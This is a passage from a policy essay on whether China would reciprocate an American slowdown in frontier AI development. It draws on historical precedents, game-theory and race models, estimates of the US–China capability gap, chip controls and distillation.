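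Within about a day of the news, more than 100 Chinese researchers signed a statement that called the experiment crazy. In December 2019 a court in Shenzhen sentenced the scientist to three years in prison and a fine of 3 million yuan. It convicted him of practising medicine illegally, because Chinese law had no crime that covered what he had done. Guidelines from 2003 already prohibited the experiment, but they carried no serious penalties.

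The law then changed quickly. Since January 2021, China's Civil Code has required research on human genes and embryos to respect health, ethics and the public interest. An amendment to the Criminal Law that took effect in March 2021, 27 months after the announcement, made implanting gene-edited embryos punishable by up to seven years in prison. Ethical guidelines from 2024 rule out clinical use of heritable gene editing for now.

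The foreign outcry probably added to the pressure, since China did not want a reputation for reckless science. But Chinese scientists and the Chinese public were angry at the same time, and a Chinese citizen had experimented on Chinese families. We cannot separate the two influences, and domestic pressure may have been enough on its own, as it was in the scandals over wrongful executions and delivery workers. Foreign restraint is very unlikely to have been the immediate cause, because no Western country made a policy change that China then copied.

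China also lost very little from the limit. Its laboratories can still edit embryos for research, as long as nobody uses an edited embryo to start a pregnancy. No army or large industry wanted gene-edited babies, and banning them did not put China behind a rival.

Biologists in China and abroad have continued to write shared rules. The Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines, a voluntary code of conduct for scientists, date from July 2021. The Chinese Foreign Ministry now promotes them abroad as a way to prevent the misuse of biology, which suggests that Beijing is more willing to support norms associated with China.

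### Military AI: agreeing to the easiest part

In Lima on 16 November 2024, Biden and Xi jointly stated that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. This is the closest of the five cases to frontier AI. The United States, Britain and France had first made a similar promise on their own about two years earlier, in 2022, and in May 2024 an American official publicly asked China and Russia to do the same.

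Persistent requests for talks may have influenced China more than the example of foreign restraint. Julian Gewirtz, who worked on China policy in Biden's National Security Council, recalls in ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* that Beijing at first gave American requests to discuss AI safety the "cold shoulder". Chinese officials were unhappy about export controls and the heated competition over AI. They changed their minds after they saw that other countries expected the two powers to lead, and that discussing AI safety had little downside for China.

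The statement also had little downside. No government is known to want a machine to launch nuclear weapons on its own, and leaders in Beijing have good reason to keep that decision for themselves. They also didn't promise to keep AI out of the systems that detect attacks and advise commanders. AI Safety in China reports that Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University thinks a total ban on AI in nuclear command and communications is unrealistic. Other countries couldn't verify compliance with the statement, because it concerns procedures and software inside the most secret part of each military.

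China has been much less consistent about wider rules for military AI:

| Date | Foreign proposal | China's choice |
|---|---|---|
| February 2023 | Call to action at the first summit on responsible military AI, in The Hague | Joined |
| 2023 | US political declaration on responsible military use of AI | Did not join |
| September 2024 | Blueprint for action at the second summit, in Seoul | Did not join |
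| February 2026 | Declaration at the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain | Did not join, and neither did the United States |

The Hague text was vague and came from a meeting hosted by the Dutch government. The political declaration was an American project that asked for more specific safeguards, so China may have objected to its origin, its content or both. By 2026 the United States was no longer setting an example for China to follow or reject. The dialogue announced that May and the Shenzhen meeting in November put the subject back on the agenda.

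Before Trump's visit to Beijing, Matt Sheehan told ChinaTalk that he had very low expectations of a grand bargain along the lines of "If you don't do it, then I won't do it". He preferred technical talks on how to test models.

### When China matched a limit, and how AI compares

Five cases that someone has picked because they are well known can't show how often China reciprocates. They leave out limits that nobody remembers because China ignored them, and others that it adopted without any fuss. They can still help to show which conditions made matching easier. Four conditions seem worth comparing:

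| | Had China finished the work it needed? | Could others check? | Did Chinese scientists share the norm? | Did restraint cost China relative power? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | Disputed | Hardly | Unknown | Little, as it had nuclear weapons |
| Nuclear tests | Only by July 1996 | Yes, except very small tests | Some weapons designers did not | Yes, but less once the new warhead was ready |
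| Anti-satellite tests | Yes, by 2007 | Yes | Little evidence | A little, in Beijing's view |
| Gene-edited babies | Nothing to finish | Partly | Yes | No |
| AI and nuclear launch | Nothing to finish | No | Apparently | No |
| Frontier AI | No | Partly | Divided | Probably a lot |

The five outcomes best fit the explanation that China accepts restraint when it would lose little power relative to its rivals. China moved fastest on gene editing and accepted the nuclear statement within about two years, and neither step weakened it against a rival. It stopped nuclear tests once stopping would put it at less of a disadvantage. However, with four conditions and only five cases, other explanations would fit nearly as well.

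China accepted two promises that nobody could verify and rejected one that everybody could, so verifiability seems to have mattered little to its choices. Verification matters more to the country that restrains itself first, because it needs to know whether its rival has followed. Half a century after Nixon's announcement, the United States was still arguing about whether China had done so on biological weapons.

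Frontier AI looks most like nuclear testing in 1992, when the leading powers had stopped and China still had work to do. Alibaba was planning far larger models in September 2026, and few Chinese developers would say they have all the capability they need. The comparison is too hopeful in one way, because Chinese weapons designers wanted something specific from their last tests, a warhead light enough for a particular missile, and could stop once they had it. AI developers have no such endpoint, since a better model would always be useful.

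The superpowers also stopped nuclear testing when further tests taught them little. American AI laboratories would give up more, because they would be slowing down while their models were still improving fast. If China took four years to follow, as it did in the 1990s, the delay would be far longer than any lead those laboratories have.

Checking compliance would also be harder. Seismometers can record a large nuclear explosion from thousands of kilometres away. Satellites can photograph large data centres, but the images don't show whether the chips inside are training a new model or answering customers' questions. Publishing model weights is a public act, however, so a limit on releasing the most dangerous models would be about as easy to monitor as the ban on destroying satellites, at least until somebody leaked or stole a model.

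Chinese AI scientists are divided, unlike the gene-editing researchers. Andrew Yao and Zhang Yaqin signed the call to ban superintelligence, while Gao Wen puts development first. A serious accident at a Chinese AI laboratory might unite them, as the birth of the gene-edited twins united biologists, but they would then have to oppose some of the country's most admired companies instead of one isolated scientist.

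China is more likely to accept limits on particular uses of AI than on the pace of development. It would give up almost nothing by promising not to connect a model to nuclear launch systems, and little by briefly delaying the release of a model with strong hacking skills, as Z.ai's two-week wait suggests. A general slowdown in frontier training has none of the features that made the gene-editing ban easy.

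Deng Jiaxian's letter from his hospital bed suggests another risk. If Chinese developers believed that a Western slowdown would lead to a treaty limiting the size of models, they would have a reason to train the largest models they could before the treaty took effect. They would need enough chips to do so, and China is short of them, whereas the weapons scientists in 1986 needed only money and permission.

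## What models of a race say about slowing down alone

In the weapons and biology cases, Beijing seemed to weigh how much power it would lose relative to its rivals by accepting a limit. A country considering limiting itself first must make a similar calculation without knowing whether others will follow. Simple mathematical models can't predict what China would do, but they can help work out how likely it would have to be to follow for slowing down alone to be worthwhile. They also allow for the possibility that Chinese AI might slow down simply because American AI did, without any persuasion.

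### Two games

Suppose two countries each choose between restraint and racing without knowing what the other will choose. The numbers below rank each country's outcomes from 1 (worst) to 4 (best).

| Outcome for one country | Stag hunt | Prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| Both show restraint | 4 | 3 |
| It races and the other shows restraint | 3 | 4 |
| Both race | 2 | 2 |
| It shows restraint and the other races | 1 | 1 |

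If the rival shows restraint with probability p, restraint in the stag hunt is worth 4p + 1(1 − p) on average, or 1 + 3p, and racing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p. The two are equal when p is one half, so restraint does at least as well as racing when p is at least one half. In the prisoner's dilemma, restraint is worth 1 + 2p and racing 2 + 2p, so racing is better by one point even if the rival is certain to show restraint.

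Swapping the payoffs of 4 and 3 matters so much because it changes which outcome a country wants most. A leader who thinks a race could end in disaster for both sides would rather have both slow down than win, which makes the game a stag hunt. Trump's remark that "whoever wins AI, wins" fits the prisoner's dilemma better.

So far the rival's choice has not depended on the first country's, but restraint becomes more attractive in both games if the rival reciprocates. Suppose the rival will certainly race if the first country races, and will match its restraint with probability r. Racing is then worth 2 in both games. Restraint is worth 1 + 3r in the stag hunt and 1 + 2r in the prisoner's dilemma, so it is the better choice when r is above 1/3 in the stag hunt and above 1/2 in the prisoner's dilemma. Even a country that would most like to win alone can gain by restraining itself first, provided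 that this changes what the rival does. Such a country has no reason to hold back if China would have adopted a limit anyway.

The thresholds also depend on how bad it is to be the only one holding back. If lone restraint in the stag hunt scores −10 instead of 1, because the rival would gain permanent dominance, p has to reach about 92 per cent. Two people who expect the same response from China could therefore still disagree about whether to slow down.

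### Small steps announced in advance

In *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962), the American psychologist Charles Osgood proposed a way to find out whether a rival will reciprocate without risking much. He wanted the United States to make a series of small concessions to the Soviet Union, in a scheme now known as GRIT:

- Announce each step beforehand, explain that it is meant to reduce tension, and invite the other side to respond in a way of its own choosing.
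- Carry out the step on schedule even if the other side has promised nothing, and keep going for a while without a response.
- Choose steps that the other side can check.
- Keep each step too small to endanger one's own security.
- Take bigger steps if the rival responds in kind, and resist firmly but proportionately if it takes advantage.

In June 1963, President Kennedy announced that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other countries did not. By August, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain had signed a treaty against such tests. Supporters of slowing down alone often cite this example, but the three countries had been negotiating for years, and the two superpowers had just finished large series of tests. China refused to sign and tested its first bomb in 1964.

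American actions in autumn 2026 only partly resembled Osgood's plan. Anthropic's six-week delay was small and had a stated length, but outsiders could not verify it, and the company did not present it as an invitation to China. Washington also tightened its chip restrictions that month, so Beijing had little reason to see a concession. A company would come closer to Osgood's plan by holding back a finished model until a date announced beforehand, because everyone could see whether it kept to that date.

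### A race in which caution costs speed

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled a single race to build the first very powerful AI. Their assumptions are simple:

- Each team has a capability c, which is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and a maximum μ.
- Each team chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest c − s wins, so precautions cost speed.
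- The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.
- A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e. The number e stands for enmity. At 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

They then looked for the Nash equilibrium, the situation in which no team can do better by changing only its own level of safety. The danger turned out to depend on what the teams know about one another. For two teams and μ = 1, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

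| | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enmity 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Enmity 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

The model's figures are illustrative and don't estimate real risks. In the model, less enmity between teams always makes the race safer. More teams usually make it more dangerous, and with five teams, full enmity and no information, the chance of disaster is 80 per cent. Surprisingly, the race is safest when teams don't know who is ahead or by how much, because a team that knows it is behind, or that a rival is close, has more reason to cut corners.

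The case in which everyone knows everything is the most relevant to a public contest between American and Chinese laboratories. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the stronger team wins, but its safety depends on its capability lead over the second team (Δ). To overtake a leader with safety s, the second team must reduce its own safety to just below s − Δ, which is then its chance of success. If it lets the leader win, it gets s(1 − e), where e is the enmity between the teams. The leader is therefore secure as long as s is no higher than Δ/e. With a lead of 0.3 and enmity of 0.5, it can choose a safety level of up to 0.6 without being overtaken. With enmity of 1, the limit falls to 0.3.

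In this model, a leader can become safer by widening its lead or by reducing enmity. But the race happens only once, so no team can slow down, see how its rival responds, and adjust. This means the model can't show whether slowing down first would lead China to slow down too. It also leaves out copying, although Chinese laboratories learn a great deal from American ones.

### When the follower depends on the leader

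If part of a follower's progress comes from the leader, a slowdown by the leader also slows the follower, whether or not anyone in the follower's country wants that. As an illustration, suppose the lead is 6 months, the leader runs at half speed for 12 months, and the follower normally keeps pace. Progress is measured in months of normal development.

| Share of the follower's progress that depends on the leader's | Leader's progress | Follower's progress | Lead afterwards |
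|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 12 | 0 |
| Half | 6 | 9 | 3 |
| All | 6 | 6 | 6 |

The general formula is:

new lead = L − (1 − d) × k × T

Here L is the original lead, d is the share of the follower's progress that depends on the leader's, k is the fraction by which the leader cuts its normal speed, and T is the length of the slowdown. With the numbers above and d = 0.5, the formula gives 6 − 0.5 × 0.5 × 12 = 3.

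Measuring the lead in calendar months would be misleading during such a slowdown. The blogger scaling01 explains in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that "months behind" usually means how long ago the frontier reached the follower's present level. In the middle row, the follower ends the year where the leader was six months earlier, so it is still six months behind, as at the start. But the lead in capability has halved, because the leader improved so little in those six months.

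ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* compares Chinese laboratories to cyclists who save energy by riding behind the leader. The laboratories train on the outputs of American models, use methods American laboratories have proven, and buy specialised training data months later at a much lower price. Some also benefit from stolen secrets or from gossip among researchers. Foreign products can also influence what Chinese laboratories choose to build. According to AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap*, a source familiar with DeepSeek thought that without ChatGPT the company would probably be working on self-driving cars.

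Following also takes much less computing power than leading. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* estimates that the computing power needed to match an existing level of capability halves every two to three months. At that rate, a laboratory with one sixteenth of the leader's computing power could achieve the same result after four halvings, or 8 to 12 months.

Dependence should shrink as the gap closes, because the follower has less left to copy. If, again only as an illustration, dependence starts at one half and falls in proportion to the lead, then after the leader has spent a year at half speed, its lead would be about 2 months instead of 3. The lead would disappear after about 17 months instead of 24. The follower also reacts late, because when the leader slows down, the follower still has six months of the leader's earlier work to learn from.

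But the formula is based on the follower's independent progress continuing at full speed, which a laboratory short of chips may not manage. Once such a laboratory has nothing left to copy, it might advance no faster than a slowed leader. It would then stop catching up even if nobody in Beijing had decided on restraint.

### How large the lead is

All of these calculations start from the size of the lead, and estimates of it vary with the measure. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. On that index, Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from 4 to 14 months. In May 2026 the group found that open models from all countries were four months behind closed ones (*Our latest work*). In the British government's cyber tests, the best Chinese open-weight models were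 four to seven months behind.

The latest estimates of the gap are higher. In September, Mozilla estimated that open-weight models were three to six months behind. By late November, the gap might have grown to nine months, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, which attributed this to tighter rules on rented chips and better defences against distillation.

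Public release dates can understate the American lead. American labs often hold back their best models for months, while Chinese labs tend to release theirs quickly, so a ChinaTalk article suggests adding about two months to Epoch's figure.

Other estimates compare scores instead of dates and can make the lead look tiny. The 2.7 per cent that Chinese commentators quoted in September comes from Stanford's AI Index. Fortune (2026) reports that it reflects a 39-point gap in March on Arena, where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. On the usual scale for such ratings, a 39-point gap means that voters prefer the American model about 56 per cent of the time. The 2.7 per cent figure means little, because the ratings' zero point is arbitrary.

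Bloomberg Intelligence put the performance gap between Chinese and American models at 6 per cent in June, down from 9 per cent in May, according to ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at about 3 per cent in October. But in late November the best Chinese model scored 47 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index and the best American model scored 65, a gap of 28 per cent. Some of the difference is due to a recent change in Artificial Analysis's method. A Chinese official who relies on Arena and an American official who relies on Artificial Analysis could each sincerely believe that the other is misrepresenting the race.

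### Chips

Chinese laboratories have talented researchers but far fewer chips than American ones. ChinaTalk uses an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that American laboratories have about 16 times as much computing power for AI, even counting what Chinese companies rent abroad. The United States produces about 50 times as much AI computing power as China, according to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*. Western export controls keep the most advanced chipmaking machines out of China, and Chinese factories can't make enough of the fast memory that AI chips need.

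China still relies heavily on American chips. 80,000 Hours expects them to provide about two-thirds of Chinese AI computing power by the end of 2027. Chinese companies buy some legally and smuggle others, but rent most of them in foreign data centres. In 2025, four engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives to train a model on rented servers and bring it home.

Some leading Chinese developers acknowledge that they trail US companies. In January 2026 Justin Lin, then head of Alibaba's Qwen models, put the chance of a Chinese company overtaking OpenAI or Anthropic within three to five years at less than 20 per cent, according to The Decoder's *Chinese AI industry admits US remains ahead for now*. Tang Jie of Zhipu thought the gap might be widening. In November, Zhipu reportedly postponed releases because it had lost access to advanced chips.

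The shortage may not last. Blablová and Rahman (2025) found in *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* that Chinese hardware was closing the gap in computing power and data transfer, although major bottlenecks remained.

The IFP estimates that a 16-fold advantage in computing power should by itself give a lead of about 13 months. Sixteen is four doublings, so each doubling would add roughly three months. At that rate, American laboratories that gave up half of their computing power would lose about three months of their lead, rather than half of it. A ChinaTalk article uses similar reasoning to argue that limits on computing power would cause the United States to lose part of its lead, but probably not all of it.

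### How much distillation matters

China is only six or seven months behind, though its shortage of chips might be expected to put it 13 months behind. The IFP attributes the difference of about 6.5 months to distillation. Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft also thinks the gap could almost double without distillation, according to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*. The article adds that, by Anthropic's count, five Chinese companies had collected more than 180 million messages from its models in five months.

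Experiments show that distillation works well for particular skills. DeepSeek trained a small model on 800,000 examples from its most powerful one, and the small model's score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6 to 45.8 per cent. Broader gains are harder to measure. In *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Epoch AI concludes, from evidence it calls patchy, that distillation probably lets a laboratory use several times less computing power, but not ten times less.

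Others think people exaggerate the importance of distillation. Beren (2026), in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, argues that the big improvements now come from reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and learns from its own successes. Examples from a stronger model make a good starting point, but DeepSeek showed with an early version of R1 that a model can learn to reason without them. Beren, who works at an AI developer that itself uses distillation, also points out that China has plenty of experts who could write training examples. Nathan Lambert, in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, called the impact of the campaigns Anthropic had disclosed "very mixed". Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told a US congressional committee in April 2026 that distillation didn't fully explain China's progress, since its laboratories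 had published genuine innovations.

In July 2026 ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, told his staff not to distil other companies' models and acknowledged that this was making ByteDance fall behind. His admission supports the view that distillation helps a company keep up, at least for a while. He reportedly thought that copying could close the gap but would make it hard to overtake the leaders. According to another report, he also wanted to avoid trouble with the White House.

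The IFP's estimate of one half shouldn't be used as d in the formula, because it is a share of the gap, not of the follower's monthly progress. Suppose the gap would be 13 months without distillation, and the leader gives up 6 months of progress, which cuts that gap to 7. If distillation always recovers half of the gap, the lead falls from 6.5 months to 3.5, much as in the middle row of the earlier table. If distillation is always worth a fixed 6.5 months, the lead falls to half a month. A single estimate of today's gap isn't enough to tell which assumption is closer to the truth.

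American companies are trying to stop distillation. Anthropic says its new measures have cut the data harvested from its models by 90 to 99 per cent, though it expects people to find ways around them. If the measures last, they will widen the American lead but also make Chinese progress less dependent on American progress. If a complete stop raised the lead from 6 months to 9 and cut that dependence from one half to zero, the lead after a year of American development at half speed would be 3 months with or without distillation. After 18 months, it would be 1.5 months with distillation and zero without it. A country planning a long slowdown might therefore keep more of its lead by letting its rival distil its models.

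Chip controls don't have this drawback, because a laboratory with fewer chips has more reason to copy. Keeping finished models private for longer might even widen the lead. If American laboratories delayed releasing new models by six months while continuing development, Chinese laboratories would lose about six months of new models to learn from. But such a delay isn't pacing, and a company could keep using its unreleased models to build better ones.

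### Who should go first, and on what terms

David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, argued that the United States was "only six to nine months ahead of China. So really, every month counts." After a Chinese model topped a coding leaderboard in July, he said that America shouldn't let excessive regulation slow it down, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*. His case is strongest if recursive self-improvement is about to speed up research. The first country to achieve it might then take a permanent lead, so a country that slowed down alone, even by a few months, could never catch up and would score −10 in the games.

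Whether the United States would lose its lead by slowing down alone depends on how fast Chinese laboratories would improve without new American models to learn from. Chinese researchers quoted by Hindustan Times suspect that recursive self-improvement may need sophisticated infrastructure that companies relying on distillation won't have. If so, China would find it hardest to overtake the United States in the period Sacks worries about most. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* argues that some safety measures also take hardly any time, including rules that require companies to publish safety policies, protect whistleblowers and test for dangerous capabilities.

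Amodei accepts much of Sacks's worry but thinks the United States can slow down safely as long as the slowdown is no larger than its lead. The formula gives the same limit when d is zero, so his rule doesn't require Beijing to reciprocate or Chinese laboratories to depend on American ones. If they do depend on them, the United States could slow down by more than his rule allows. *Racing to the Precipice* also supports him, because in its model a leader with a bigger advantage can take more safety precautions.

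It is less clear how much slowing his rule allows. American laboratories could run at half speed for 6 months if their lead is 3 months, or for 18 months if it is 9. He believed that the controls he proposed would "widen America's lead significantly over the next 3-5 years", as quoted in Sputnik's *Anthropic CEO’s China AI Curbs Draw Criticism as ‘Hostile’ and ‘Groundless’* (2026). Anthropic had argued in a paper in May that Chinese laboratories have world-class talent but are held back by their shortage of computing power.

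Amodei's plan depends on whether the controls can hold China back for years before it replaces American chips. The wider gap reported in November is encouraging for him, but it covers only a few weeks. Washington may also hesitate to enforce stricter controls. NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower* explains that Beijing could retaliate by restricting exports of rare earths, which American weapons and electronics need.

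Zilan Qian, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, objects that no lead will feel large enough. When she visited Washington, several people told her that the United States should get further ahead so it could be comfortable with pacing. She asked how far, and nobody had a clear answer. She thinks anxious Americans respond to good news about their models by finding another Chinese advantage, such as electricity, data or talent. China does generate about twice as much electricity as the United States, but power can't replace missing chips. As for talent, of 100 researchers of Chinese origin who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025.

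If she is right, widening the lead will only delay the slowdown it was supposed to make possible. A president or company could prove her wrong by announcing beforehand how large a lead, on what measure, would be enough. Amodei asked for a lead "as large as possible", which sets no threshold. But Anthropic and OpenAI say they slowed down in autumn 2026 without waiting for the lead to reach a particular size. Their government did not follow them, and Trump still opposed global regulation when he was in Shenzhen, while estimates of the lead were rising.

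Critics of the chip controls fear that the controls make China less likely to reciprocate. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, argues in ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition* that tighter controls would undermine cooperation on safety and could speed up China's development of its own chips. Engineers may one day be able to build checks into American chips that show how a laboratory uses them, but these would be useless in China if laboratories there had stopped using American chips.

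Action against distillation can cause resentment too. Developers everywhere use the technique legitimately, for example to make smaller versions of their own models (CNAS, 2026). Fudan University's *America's "Adversarial Distillation" Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026) calls distillation a widely accepted industry technique that American companies have relabelled as theft.

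Ding also doubts that a large American lead would make AI safer, and he cites Armstrong and colleagues in support. But the passage he quotes is about adding more teams when each knows only its own capability. When capabilities are public, a larger lead increases safety in their model. Ding could have made a better argument from the model's treatment of enmity. If controls widened the leader's advantage from 0.3 to 0.4 and enmity stayed at 0.5, the leader could raise its safety from 0.6 to 0.8. If the controls also raised enmity to 0.8, its safety would fall from 0.6 to 0.5, making the race more dangerous despite the bigger lead.

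Ding's case depends on whether China would accept a limit on its own labs in exchange for the United States easing the controls, a trade the United States has never offered.
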